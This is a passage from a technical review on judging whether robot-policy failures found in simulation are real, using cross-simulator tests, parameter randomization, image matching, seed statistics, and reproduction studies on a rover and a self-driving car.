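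A policy trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. Lei and colleagues emphasize that this is 52.8 percentage points higher than the result for a policy trained in Isaac Sim alone, but it is only 6.4 points higher than the result for one trained in Isaac Gym alone. Training in several simulators one after another worked less well, probably because later training overwrote what the policy had learned in the earlier simulators.

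Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators can be closer to reality than any single one. They describe simulator i by Tᵢ, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a mixture with weights wᵢ by

T_Q = Σ wᵢ Tᵢ

The distance between a simulator and reality is the simulator's largest error over all states and actions. It limits how much a policy's score can change on the real robot. The proof assumes that some mixture of simulators is closer to reality than the best single simulator, which is most of what the proof is meant to show.

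If reality is deterministic, a mixture of simulators can be closer to it than the individual simulators only when they make their worst errors in different situations. Suppose the real robot's foot always lands in the same place, one simulator puts it 2 millimetres too far left, and another puts it 2 millimetres too far right. A mixture uses each wrong position half the time rather than averaging them, so the average error is still 2 millimetres. Similarly, a second engine exposes an artifact during screening only if it does not make the same error in the same scene.

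Lei and colleagues ran policies trained in several simulators on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and report that all of them worked without further training. They do not give the number of trials or compare these policies with ones trained in a single simulator. They also randomized physical parameters during training, so the success cannot be credited to the mixture of engines alone.

### Why a transferred policy is not a transferred failure

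Even if PolySim had worked perfectly on the robot in hundreds of trials, that would not show that failures shared by several engines are real. A policy transfers if it succeeds despite the differences between engines, whereas a failure transfers if the same policy fails again in the same scene despite those differences. Training can make a policy tolerant enough to succeed in engines that all model contact quite inaccurately, which leaves open whether its few remaining failures are real.

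A policy can have the same success rate in two engines but fail in different scenes. If it succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes in each engine, the 20 failures could occur in the same scenes in both or in entirely different ones. A screen for failures that persist across engines would find 20 candidates in the first case and none in the second.

Teams also don't usually collect the evidence needed to evaluate a screen. When a policy falls in a second engine such as MuJoCo, the team will normally retrain it rather than risk the robot, so they never learn whether it would have fallen on hardware too. Their hardware trials therefore measure only how often policies that passed in the second engine succeed on the robot.

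Screening still requires a policy that transfers between simulators. A policy from Isaac Sim that succeeds in only 4% of its attempts in MuJoCo will fail there in almost any scene, so nearly every candidate failure from Isaac Sim would recur, whether real or not.

### From 97.65% to zero

In an extreme case reported in *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of the tests from the LIBERO benchmark, which uses MuJoCo. Kim had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's task sets. In Isaac Sim with the Newton engine, it failed all 68 scenarios of Kim's own pick-and-place test suite, also called ROBOGATE.

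Kim calls this a cross-simulator gap and describes the evaluation conditions as "otherwise-identical", but later in the paper lists different object meshes, materials, workspace layouts and cameras. The 68 scenarios include cluttered scenes, slippery surfaces and transparent objects. The two percentages therefore come from different tasks, and the physics engine is only one of many differences between them.

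Contact physics is an unlikely cause of these failures. All 68 were grasp misses, which Kim defines as the gripper closing without touching the object, so the contact solver could not have made the gripper eject the object or let it slip. More likely causes are the images the model received and the way the simulator carried out its commands. The model takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but Kim's description of the Isaac Sim setup mentions only a single camera that captures the screen. The setup also multiplies the model's outputs by fixed factors to turn them into movements, and an unsuitable factor would make the arm stop short of the object or overshoot it. Kim suspects such a mismatch in another model, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenarios.

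Kim cites a scripted controller that succeeded in all 68 scenarios as evidence that the setup works. Its success shows that the robot can physically do the tasks, but it does not test the camera images, because the script calculates its movements from known positions. All seven learned models that Kim tried scored zero, even in the 20 ordinary scenarios with standard objects and lighting. A common cause in the setup or the scenes is at least as likely to explain these failures as seven separate weaknesses.

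Models' scores can also collapse without a change of simulator. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a study in which the scores of models that had achieved above 90% on LIBERO fell almost to zero after changes to object positions, starting states, instructions or surroundings within LIBERO. The changed scenes in ROBOGATE could therefore explain most of the drop even if both engines computed identical physics.

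If a laboratory used these scenarios to screen GR00T's few LIBERO failures, every failure would seem to persist. The control scenes would reveal the problem, because the model would fail in those too. To find out how much the engine contributes, the laboratory would have to rebuild the LIBERO scenes in Isaac Sim with the same meshes, cameras and action scaling, and confirm that the model still succeeds in most of them before comparing the failures.

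## Evidence from varying contact parameters, images and random seeds

A laboratory can also rerun the candidate in the original engine with different friction, images or policy seed. These reruns take minutes to prepare, while rebuilding a scene in another engine can take days. However, the changes can themselves cause failures, so a candidate may persist only because the rerun was harder than the original.

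### Choosing ranges for contact parameters

Each parameter's range should cover the laboratory's uncertainty about the real objects and robot. Scales give the mass of a can to within a gram or so. To measure friction, an engineer can lay a flat piece of the can's metal on a plate covered with fingertip rubber and tilt the plate until the metal slides. The friction coefficient is the tangent of the angle at which sliding starts, so angles between 24 and 29 degrees in repeated tests mean a coefficient between about 0.45 and 0.55. The delay is the time between the computer sending a command and the joint starting to move.

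Stiffness and damping are harder to measure directly, so engineers usually fit them to recordings. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for the motors of a robot arm in SIMPLER, a simulator for testing policies trained on real data. They replayed recorded commands in simulation and looked for the stiffness p and damping d with the lowest loss:

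L(p, d) = mean position error + mean rotation error of the gripper

A random search, repeated twice within narrower ranges, found the best values. With values copied from the real controller, the simulated gripper missed a can that the real one had picked up.

To test the fit, Li and colleagues compared how the simulator and the real robot ranked several policies. For each policy, they identified the others that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest difference in real success rate. They then averaged these differences across policies. The average was 3 percentage points with the fitted values, and 7 and 10 points with two other settings whose losses were about two and three times as large.

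Mass and friction mattered less for ranking. Li and colleagues varied the mass of an empty can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the fingers from 0.25 to 2.0. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line, stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, but the success rates changed by up to 15%. This result is more reassuring for comparing policies than for screening failures. If a policy's success rate drops from 80% to 65%, at least 15 of every 100 episodes end differently, even if every other policy drops too and the ranking stays the same.

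Jain, Zhang and colleagues saw such a general drop in *POLARIS*, which turns video scans of real scenes into simulated ones. They randomized controller gains by ±10% and friction and mass by ±20% around values fitted to the real system. The correlation with real scores stayed at 0.76 or above, but every policy did worse. Randomized physics is therefore harder on average, and some candidates will persist for that reason alone. The laboratory should run its control scenes through the same draws. If the controls fail in 30% of the draws and a candidate fails in 35%, the candidate has hardly persisted.

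The range of friction values tested affects the verdict. In a hypothetical case, a can slips from a policy's grip whenever the friction coefficient is below 0.4. The search used the engine's default of 0.35 and recorded a failure.

| Range of friction coefficients | Draws in which the can slips |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.40, around the default | 100% |
| 0.45 to 0.55, from a tilt test | 0% |
| 0.20 to 0.80, to be on the safe side | 33% |

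If the tilt test is right, the real can won't slip, and sampling around the default has confirmed a failure that is only a simulation artifact. With the wide range, the result depends on the pass rule. A rule that requires one failure will probably keep the candidate, while one that requires failure in half the draws will probably reject it. If the real coefficient is 0.35 after all, the failure is real, but the wide range still gives a 33% failure rate, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

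Each engine may need its own range of contact parameters, since Drake and Bullet needed very different friction coefficients to reproduce the same cube throws. Fitted parameters can also compensate for one another, so drawing stiffness and damping independently may produce combinations that match no recording. It is safer to draw from all the combinations that reproduce the recordings about equally well.

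Varying a simulator's parameters cannot account for a feature that none of them represents. In *A Monte Carlo Approach to Closing the Reality Gap*, Lyons, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2020) developed driving software for a small vehicle on a flat simulated field, then ran it on a real field with a steep ramp. Varying friction or mass would not have added the ramp. Their method finds where real and simulated runs diverge and corrects the simulator there, but it requires real runs first. A laboratory can also miss a failure by leaving an existing parameter fixed, as with the overlap-removal speed in the case of the ejected can.

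### Pseudo-reality

The largest test of whether altered simulators predict real results used swarms of small wheeled robots. It varied sensor and motor noise but not contact parameters.

*On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) points out that moving from simulation to reality does not affect all controllers equally, so a controller that beats another in simulation may lose to it on real robots. Ligot and Birattari, in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, reproduced this effect without robots. They designed controllers in one simulation model and tested them in a second, which they called a pseudo-reality. Performance dropped, although the second model was no more complex than the first. They had selected the second model by trial and error to imitate known results from real robots, but performance also dropped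 in models sampled at random around the original.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which an automatic design method exploits details of the model it works in that are missing elsewhere. A failure search exploits simulator errors in much the same way.

*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) then tested the idea on 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies. The controllers came from 18 design methods and covered 45 missions, such as collecting virtual items or gathering on a black patch of floor. All had already run on real e-puck robots. Ligot and Birattari reran them in the design simulator, the hand-picked pseudo-reality and models with randomly drawn noise.

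| Noise setting | Design simulator | Hand-picked pseudo-reality | Range for random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensor | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground sensor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of missing a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

They measured the accuracy of each prediction by

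error = ((predicted performance − real performance) / real performance)²

They also counted how often each simulator picked the better of two controllers, over 43,520 pairs.

| | Design simulator | Hand-picked pseudo-reality | One random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Better controller picked, all pairs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Pairs from different families of methods | 51% | 67% | 60% |
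| Pairs from the same family | 45% | 46% | 45% |

The error is squared, so a median of 0.26 means that a typical prediction missed by about half the real performance. The design simulator's median was much worse at 1.0, the same as predicting zero for every controller. But the improvement came almost entirely from evolved neural networks. Their median error fell from almost 26 in the design simulator to 1 in the hand-picked pseudo-reality, which is still no better than predicting zero. For controllers written by people or assembled from ready-made modules, the error was about 0.1 or less in every simulator.

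The rankings show a similar pattern. Rankings from the altered simulators often separated a fragile family of controllers from a robust one, but within a family they were no better than chance. Screening involves the harder, within-family version of this task, because all the candidates come from the same policy.

Ligot and Birattari tested whether the pseudo-reality was simply more realistic than the original simulator. They designed 80 new controllers, half in each simulator, and ran them on 20 real robots. Controllers from a modular method lost 29% of their simulated performance if designed in the original simulator and 25% if designed in the pseudo-reality. For an evolutionary method, the losses were 81% and 86%. Designing in the pseudo-reality therefore brought no clear benefit, which suggests that the pseudo-reality probably predicted better because the original controllers had not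 adapted to it.

Surprisingly, the distance between a random model and the design simulator had almost no correlation with accuracy. Taking the median over 50 random models instead of one reduced the error by 28%, to about 0.30, but using 100 or 500 models did not reduce it further. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* uses a pseudo-reality as a routine check, running each controller ten times in each of two simulators.

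These results do not justify copying the noise settings into a screen. Light readings run from 0 to 1, so noise of up to 0.9 in either direction almost hides them, and nobody would arrive at such a value by measuring a real sensor. The noise worked as a stress test because the evolved controllers did far better in the design simulator than in reality, and a simulator that made their task harder lowered the predictions towards the real values. A screen starts with failures, and extra noise will make more of them persist, whether or not they would occur on the real robot. Stress tests are better suited to scenes in which the policy succeeded, where they may reveal weaknesses that the search missed.

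### Matching the images or varying them

Li and colleagues compared two approaches to simulated images. In matched scenes, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot, projected real textures onto the objects and recoloured the arm. In varied scenes, they changed the background, lighting, table texture and number of surrounding objects, and averaged the results. They ran six policies in both kinds of scene and compared the success rates with those on a real robot.

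| Task | Correlation, matched scenes | Correlation, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| Move one object near another | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Drawer tasks | 0.942 | 0.486 |
| Average | 0.924 | 0.778 |

Matching did better on average, but only because of the drawer tasks. When opening and closing drawers, the best policy succeeded in 87% of real trials, 73% of matched simulations and 32% of varied ones. The policy Octo-Base picked up the can in 29% of real trials, but in only 17% of matched simulations and 0.6% of varied ones. If a laboratory screened Octo-Base's failures with these varied scenes, almost every candidate and almost every control would persist.

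Matching only part of a simulated image to the real scene can be little better than matching none of it. Li and colleagues tested three policies on the drawers and found that simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 points with nothing matched, 20 with only the background matched, 25 with the background and drawer matched, and 14 with the robot matched as well. They suspect that inconsistencies between the parts of an image confuse the policies. A screen that swaps only the background may therefore introduce a new source of failure.

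A different renderer can also have a large effect. SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, but in varied scenes the RT-1 policy picked up the can in 90% of trials in SAPIEN and 41% in Isaac Sim, compared with 85% in reality. The images are a likely reason for the gap between simulators, although Li and colleagues did not test their effect separately. The correlation with real results was 0.96 or higher in both simulators, so the ranking again held even though many episodes had different outcomes.

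Some image changes matter far more than others. The next table shows how much each one changed the success rate of a version of RT-1, in percentage points and regardless of direction. The real-world figures come from a separate tabletop study.

| Change | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 5 | 3 |
| Lighting | 6 | 8 |
| Surrounding objects | 8 | 11 |
| Table texture | 14 | 39 |
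| Camera position | 47 | 46 |

A laboratory should therefore limit camera shifts to its camera calibration error, because a larger shift is likely to make successful scenes fail as well. It can vary lighting with less caution. In the can task, both darker and brighter lighting raised this policy's simulated success rate from 92% to 96%, so a lighting change can also turn a few failures into successes.

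SIMPLER (2024) uses background photographs that work only with a fixed camera, while most recent policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. POLARIS renders the whole scene in three dimensions and can supply both views. In tests that separated image errors from physics errors, Jain and colleagues found that the images caused most of the mismatch. They reduce it by briefly training each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations before testing it in simulation. This improves the ranking of policies but is risky when screening for failures, because the extra training may remove a failure that remains in the original policy, which is the one the robot will run.

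### Editing real images

A laboratory can avoid using a renderer by starting from real photographs. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to edit pictures from a robot's cameras, for example to turn the light blue or add a person beside the table. They produced about 100 edited images for each of twelve conditions. A second AI model discarded edits that did not match the instruction.

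The policy never acts on these images. Instead, the method compares how the policy's network represents each edited image with how it represents its training images. If the edited image is too far from its nearest neighbours among them, the method flags it as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The predicted success rate for a condition is then

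predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged

They checked the predictions for two grasping policies in more than 500 trials on a real robot. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone can produce an average error of up to 9 points, so the 10-point error is close to the best result possible in this test. For one policy, the method correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres would reduce success far more than a person standing close by. The table change cut the real success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

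This is strong evidence that a policy's sensitivity to images can be predicted without a simulator, but it applies to conditions, not single candidates. The method uses only the first image of each episode, so it cannot detect a grasp that goes wrong halfway. It also misses changes that are invisible to cameras, such as a heavier can. Editing the lighting does not move the shadows, and an added object may have different shapes in the edited overhead and wrist images.

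A screen could use the same comparison. If the policy's network places the rendered image of a candidate failure far from all real images but places a photograph of the same arrangement close to them, the renderer is a likely cause of the failure. Taking the photograph requires the real objects but no robot trial.

### Rendering and physics in the same simulator

A simulator's images and physics can matter equally for one task and very unequally for another. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from scans of a real scene, then made either its images or its physics worse. To worsen the images, they kept the colours recorded by a phone instead of matching them to the robot's cameras. To worsen the physics, they gave every part of a soft object the same stiffness instead of fitting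 each part to a video, and they gave a rigid T-shaped block the wrong friction. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

| Simulator | Packing a plush toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and physics fitted | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Wrong colours | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Cruder physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |

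Wrong colours hurt block pushing the most, a task in which the policy has to judge the block's position precisely. Cruder physics hurt toy packing the most, because the toy's limbs no longer fitted into the box. The rows do not prove that colours matter more than physics for the block, since Zhang and colleagues could have chosen a larger error in friction. Each success rate also comes from only 16 to 27 episodes. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 episodes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%.

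Still, the table gives some guidance on which reruns to do first. A laboratory should start by checking the images for candidates that depend on precise vision, and the stiffness for candidates that involve soft objects.

### When the lighting causes the failure

Tests that vary images usually treat lighting as a nuisance. If a policy releases a can beside the basket under every lamp, lighting is not the cause, and the failure's persistence rightly counts in the candidate's favour. But if a low lamp casts a shadow that the policy mistakes for the rim of the basket, the failure disappears when the lamp moves, and an ordinary pass rule rejects it. That rejection is a mistake if the robot will work beside such a lamp, because the search was meant to find failures of this kind.

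The laboratory should therefore decide which conditions belong to the candidate before it varies anything. If the candidate is "a can, a basket and a low lamp on the left", the lamp stays where it is, and the reruns change only the exposure, shadow softness and colour conversion used to render the scene. A failure that persists through these changes probably comes from the light, and the hardware trial has to use the same lamp. If the failure disappears when the shadow is slightly softer, the renderer is the more likely cause.

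Reruns can reveal that lighting matters even if nobody knew it beforehand. A failure might recur in nine of ten runs with the lamp on the left and in none with the lamp elsewhere, a pattern that an average of, say, 20% over all lighting conditions would hide. The laboratory should record results by condition and keep the candidate if the robot may encounter the condition in which it fails.

Li and colleagues varied the simulated arm's colours and found that Octo-Base was sensitive to the arm's appearance, which tests on a real arm confirmed. Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of trials with one set of corrected colours. When they wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero, while that of RT-1-X, a less sensitive policy, fell from 76% to 52%. The original simulated failures were still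 a poor guide to how Octo-Base would do with an unwrapped arm.

### How many policy seeds

One rerun with a new policy seed says little about how often a candidate fails. If it fails with probability q in each run, the probability of exactly k failures in n runs is

P(k) = C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. Suppose a laboratory wants to separate candidates that fail 20% of the time from those that fail 80% of the time, and goes by the majority of runs. With five runs, a 20% candidate fails three times with probability 5.1%, four times with probability 0.6% and five times with probability 0.03%, so it gets the wrong verdict 5.8% of the time. An 80% candidate gets the wrong verdict equally often.

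| Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 7 | 3% |
| 9 | 2% |
| 11 | 1% |

The laboratory can save runs by stopping early. Each failure multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis over the 20% one by four, and each success divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the laboratory stops as soon as one count leads the other by three, it picks the wrong hypothesis 1.5% of the time and needs about five runs on average. Fixing the number of runs in advance would require about twice as many for the same accuracy.

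Distinguishing frequencies that are closer together takes far more runs. To separate 40% from 60% with at most 5% wrong verdicts, a laboratory needs about 65 runs per candidate. Few screens can include that many, and it is better to report that a candidate is near 50% than to force it into either class.

Studies of whole policies often use fewer seeds. Li and colleagues averaged Octo's results over three seeds, which is reasonable because they also averaged over many can positions. With only three runs of a single scene, the conclusion would be wrong 10% of the time, even in the easy case of telling a 20% failure rate from an 80% one.

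A stricter rule does not make up for too few runs. MultiSim's rule of five failures in five runs already rejects many candidates that fail often, and it rejects nearly all rare failures. If in 10% of runs the arm swings towards where a person would stand, the chance that it does so in all five runs is 1 in 100,000, even though this failure may be the most important one on the list.

Requiring only one failure is better here but needs more runs. With five runs, the laboratory has a 41% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 10% of runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs, or 59 if the failure occurs in 5% of runs. The same rule would let through most ordinary drops and misses, so the laboratory should reserve it for failures that could injure someone or break the robot. One recurrence in 29 runs is weak evidence that such a failure is real, so the laboratory will often learn more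 by checking the recording for a contact error than by running another batch of seeds.

### Other training seeds

Retraining the policy with another training seed does not separate real failures from artifacts. If five retrained policies all fail in the same scene, the cause is probably not a peculiarity of one network. It could be a gap in the training data, but it could also be a basket that no policy can reach or a contact solver that ejects every can.

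If only the original policy fails, a fault in the scene is less likely, but the failure may still happen on the robot, because the robot will run that policy. A rule that passes a failure only if several retrained policies also fail would discard it. Training seeds are more useful after a failure has reproduced on hardware, when the engineers have to decide whether to collect more data or just train again.

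Researchers who evaluate training methods need several training seeds. Jain and colleagues repeated their short simulated training five times to check that the improvement did not depend on one lucky run. Swarm researchers likewise generate about ten controllers to judge each design method.

### Changing everything at once

Varying contact parameters, images and seeds together takes fewer runs than varying them separately, but the result is harder to interpret. As with additional engines, each further change can make some real failures disappear. For some policies, the combination may be so hard that every run fails, as nearly happened to Octo-Base with varied images alone. The combined result doesn't show which change was responsible in either case. Ligot and Birattari's hand-picked pseudo-reality has the same limitation because it changed the noise of the wheels, the light sensors and the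 detection of neighbours together.

To find the cause, a laboratory can test the changes separately and in combination, using the same number of policy seeds for each condition. In this invented example, a can slips out of the gripper in 9 of 10 runs under the original conditions.

| | Original images | Corrected images |
|---|---|---|
| Original friction | 9 of 10 fail | 8 of 10 fail |
| Measured friction | 8 of 10 fail | 1 of 10 fails |

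Only both corrections together remove the failure. The scene probably had two faults, each sufficient to make the can slip: the fingers had too little friction, and the rendered image led the policy to grip too close to the edge. A laboratory that tried one change at a time would have concluded that the failure was robust. If the counts had been 9, 1, 1 and 0 instead, the failure would have needed both faults at once, and correcting either would have been enough. Ten runs per cell are enough for differences this large, because eight failures against one would occur less than 1% of the time if the true frequencies were equal.

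With many parameters, testing every combination takes too long. If 16 parameters changed and the failure disappeared, the laboratory can return eight of them to their original values and see whether the failure comes back. If it does, the cause is among those eight, and if not, it is probably among the others. Narrowing 16 parameters down to one takes four such steps, or about 20 runs with the early-stopping rule. This works if a single parameter is responsible. If the failure occurs only when two parameters both have their original values, and they are in different halves, restoring either half alone won't bring it back. Delta debugging, a method from software testing, handles this case by keeping one half at its original values while it searches the other.

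## Evidence from repeating simulated failures on physical machines

A few studies have tested simulated failures on real machines and counted how many recurred. Those described here each used a single simulator to select the failures, without a full screen using a second engine, redrawn contact parameters and several policy seeds. Their results therefore show how well a single simulator predicts real failures, and a full screen would have to predict them better to justify the extra work.

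### A rover with noise in its camera image

The closest test is in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, where 95% of simulated failures recurred on a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. The rover follows a track marked with coloured tape, and a neural network sets its speed and turning rate from its front camera image. The study looks for patterns of image noise that make the rover leave the track. Each pattern has up to ten small discs of noise, which together cover less than a tenth of the image.

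The search for these patterns applied each one to 51 representative camera images and measured how much the network's steering changed, favouring patterns that had a large effect but altered few pixels. The researchers then ran each of the 600 resulting patterns twice in Gazebo. Because the search did not use a simulator, it could not exploit Gazebo's errors, which makes Gazebo a fair screen for the patterns it found.

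The researchers picked 60 patterns to test on the robot. Thirty had driven the simulated rover off the track, ten of them quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten late. The other 30 had not, and they ranged from few altered pixels to many. The researchers ran each pattern once on the robot and twice in Gazebo, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Left the track on the robot | Stayed on the track |
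|---|---|---|
| Left the track in Gazebo | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track in Gazebo | 28 | 31 |

In the bottom row, which few studies fill in, 47% of the comparisons ended in a real failure.

The 120 comparisons are not independent, because each robot run counts twice. The 95% figure is therefore based on about 30 patterns. If 28 of 30 had failed on the robot, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 78% to 99%.

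The physical track was also harder than the simulated one. The Gazebo track was a large oval with long straight sections, while the physical robot drove on a U-shaped track with tighter turns. The researchers chose different layouts to see whether the patterns worked on both. But a harder track makes any pattern more likely to cause a failure, which raises both the reproduction rate and the number of physical failures that don't appear in Gazebo.

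The rover could complete the physical track without noise, and after each recharge it had to drive two clean laps before testing continued. The researchers tried noise patterns from an unguided search only in Gazebo. Physical runs with those patterns would have shown how often arbitrary noise pushes the rover off the track.

The test also involved no grasping or pushing. The same noise can be added to a real image as easily as to a simulated one, so the researchers avoided most of the difficulty of rebuilding a scene. A 95% reproduction rate for image noise is weak evidence that failures that depend on friction or on how an engine handles overlapping objects would also reproduce.

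### Correcting for the choice of patterns

Gazebo failures made up half of the 60 patterns but about 70% of the full set of 600. The sample therefore contains too many patterns that Gazebo rejected. Assuming that the robot would have behaved the same way on the remaining patterns, its failure rate over all 600 would be

0.70 × 58/61 + 0.30 × 28/59 ≈ 0.81

The first term is the share of patterns that fail in both Gazebo and reality, and the second is the share that fail only in reality.

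| | The 60 patterns tested | All 600 patterns (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on the robot | 72% | 81% |
| Fail on the robot after failing in Gazebo | 95% | 95% |
| Enrichment | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Discard rate | 33% | 18% |

The right-hand column is only an estimate, because the 70% figure is the median over 30 separate searches rather than the share in the pooled set, and the researchers did not choose the 60 patterns at random within each group.

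An enrichment of 1.2 is close to the maximum possible here. If 81% of all patterns fail on the robot, even a perfect screen would reach only 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23. Gazebo sorted these patterns well, but there was little to gain, because a laboratory with this rover could have tested patterns at random, without simulation, and about four in five would have failed.

### Requiring both Gazebo runs to fail

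The two Gazebo runs allow a rough test of a stricter pass rule. On the robot, 43 of the 60 patterns caused a failure. Let n₂, n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of these 43 that failed in two, one and none of their Gazebo runs. The published counts require

n₂ + n₁ + n₀ = 43 and 2n₂ + n₁ = 58

From these equations alone, n₂ could be anywhere from 15 to 29. The study also mentions 27 patterns that failed "in both environments". These cannot be all the patterns that failed on the robot and at least once in Gazebo, because 27 patterns could account for at most 54 of the 58 Gazebo failures. Most likely, the 27 patterns failed in both Gazebo runs and on the robot. In that case, four other patterns that failed on the robot failed in only one Gazebo run, and 12 failed in neither.

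| A pattern passes if it fails in | Real failures that pass | Harmless patterns that pass | Reproduction rate | Discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Gazebo run | 31 of 43 | 2 or 3 of 17 | 91% to 94% | 28% |
| Both Gazebo runs | 27 of 43 | 0 or 1 of 17 | 96% to 100% | 37% |

The stricter rule removes one to three harmless patterns but also four real failures. Enrichment in the sample rises from about 1.3 to between 1.3 and 1.4. At least 15 real failures and at most one harmless pattern pass the stricter rule, so its reproduction rate is at least 94% even if the 27 has another meaning.

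If this reading is right, chance explains few of the failures that Gazebo missed. Of the 43 tests that failed on the physical robot, 12 stayed on the track in both Gazebo runs, so repeating them a few more times in Gazebo would probably have reproduced only some of those failures.

Gazebo also gave some indication of how severe a failure would be on the robot. Patterns that drove the simulated rover off the track early tended to drive the physical one off early too, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two failure times. The reported p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ matches 58 pairs of runs, which again counts robot runs twice. With 27 patterns, the p-value would be about 0.0006, so the correlation is still unlikely to be due to chance. A laboratory with little robot time could start with the patterns that fail earliest in simulation.

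### A self-driving car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated failures of a full-size car on a test track in California. They ran each test several times, which shows how much results on a real machine vary. The car, running the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated on the way. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting to cross, how far it walks before hesitating, and how long it then stands still. A run counts as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres of each other.

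The team ran 1,294 tests in a simulated copy of the site, and about 2% were unsafe. They picked seven cases for the track and ran them 23 times in total. Two were unsafe in simulation. Three, which the team called marginal, were safe but had settings close to those of unsafe tests. The other two were safe and had only safe tests around them.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe runs on the track |
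|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 other runs was unsafe. If all runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But runs of the same case are not independent, and only two cases represent all the simulated failures. The team also left out a second group of unsafe tests, in which the pedestrian waits longer, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

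Whether the two simulated failures count as reproduced depends on how many of the physical runs must be unsafe. Both count if one unsafe run is enough, one counts if most runs must be unsafe, and neither counts if every run must be. In the first case, the car hit the dummy in one run and stayed more than 6 metres away in another.

Some of this spread arose because the dummy's motor could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. To separate this from other causes, Fremont and colleagues measured the actual timings in four track runs, entered them in the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. They compared the paths by their worst deviation, in metres or seconds. Repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4, and from the real run by 5 to 11. Running more simulations would therefore not have shown how far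 the real car's path would differ from the simulated ones.

Only one run among the safe and marginal cases was unsafe. In simulation, the car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in that case, farther than in one of the two safe cases, and the case counted as marginal only because similar tests had failed. A screen could therefore rerun each candidate with slightly different settings and record how many of the reruns fail, although a single run is weak evidence that this works better than looking at the candidate's own margin.

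Runs of the same case also failed for different reasons. In the first case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second in the run that ended in a collision, and kept switching between yielding and overtaking in the other unsafe run. In the second case, one unsafe run came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and two came from the same switching between yielding and overtaking. If a reproduced failure had to have the same cause as the simulated one, at most three of the five unsafe runs could count.

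Enrichment over the 23 runs was 62.5% / 26% ≈ 2.4. It could be much higher over all 1,294 tests, because only 2% of them failed in simulation. If one in 15 of the others would be unsafe on the track, the overall unsafe rate would be about 8% and enrichment about 8. If none would be, enrichment would be 50. The two safest cases had no incidents in five runs, but that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 52%, which would lower enrichment to 1.2. Simulation probably helped far more here than with the rover, since unsafe runs were rare, but the track test does not show by how much.

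### Printed plugs, bottles and screwdrivers

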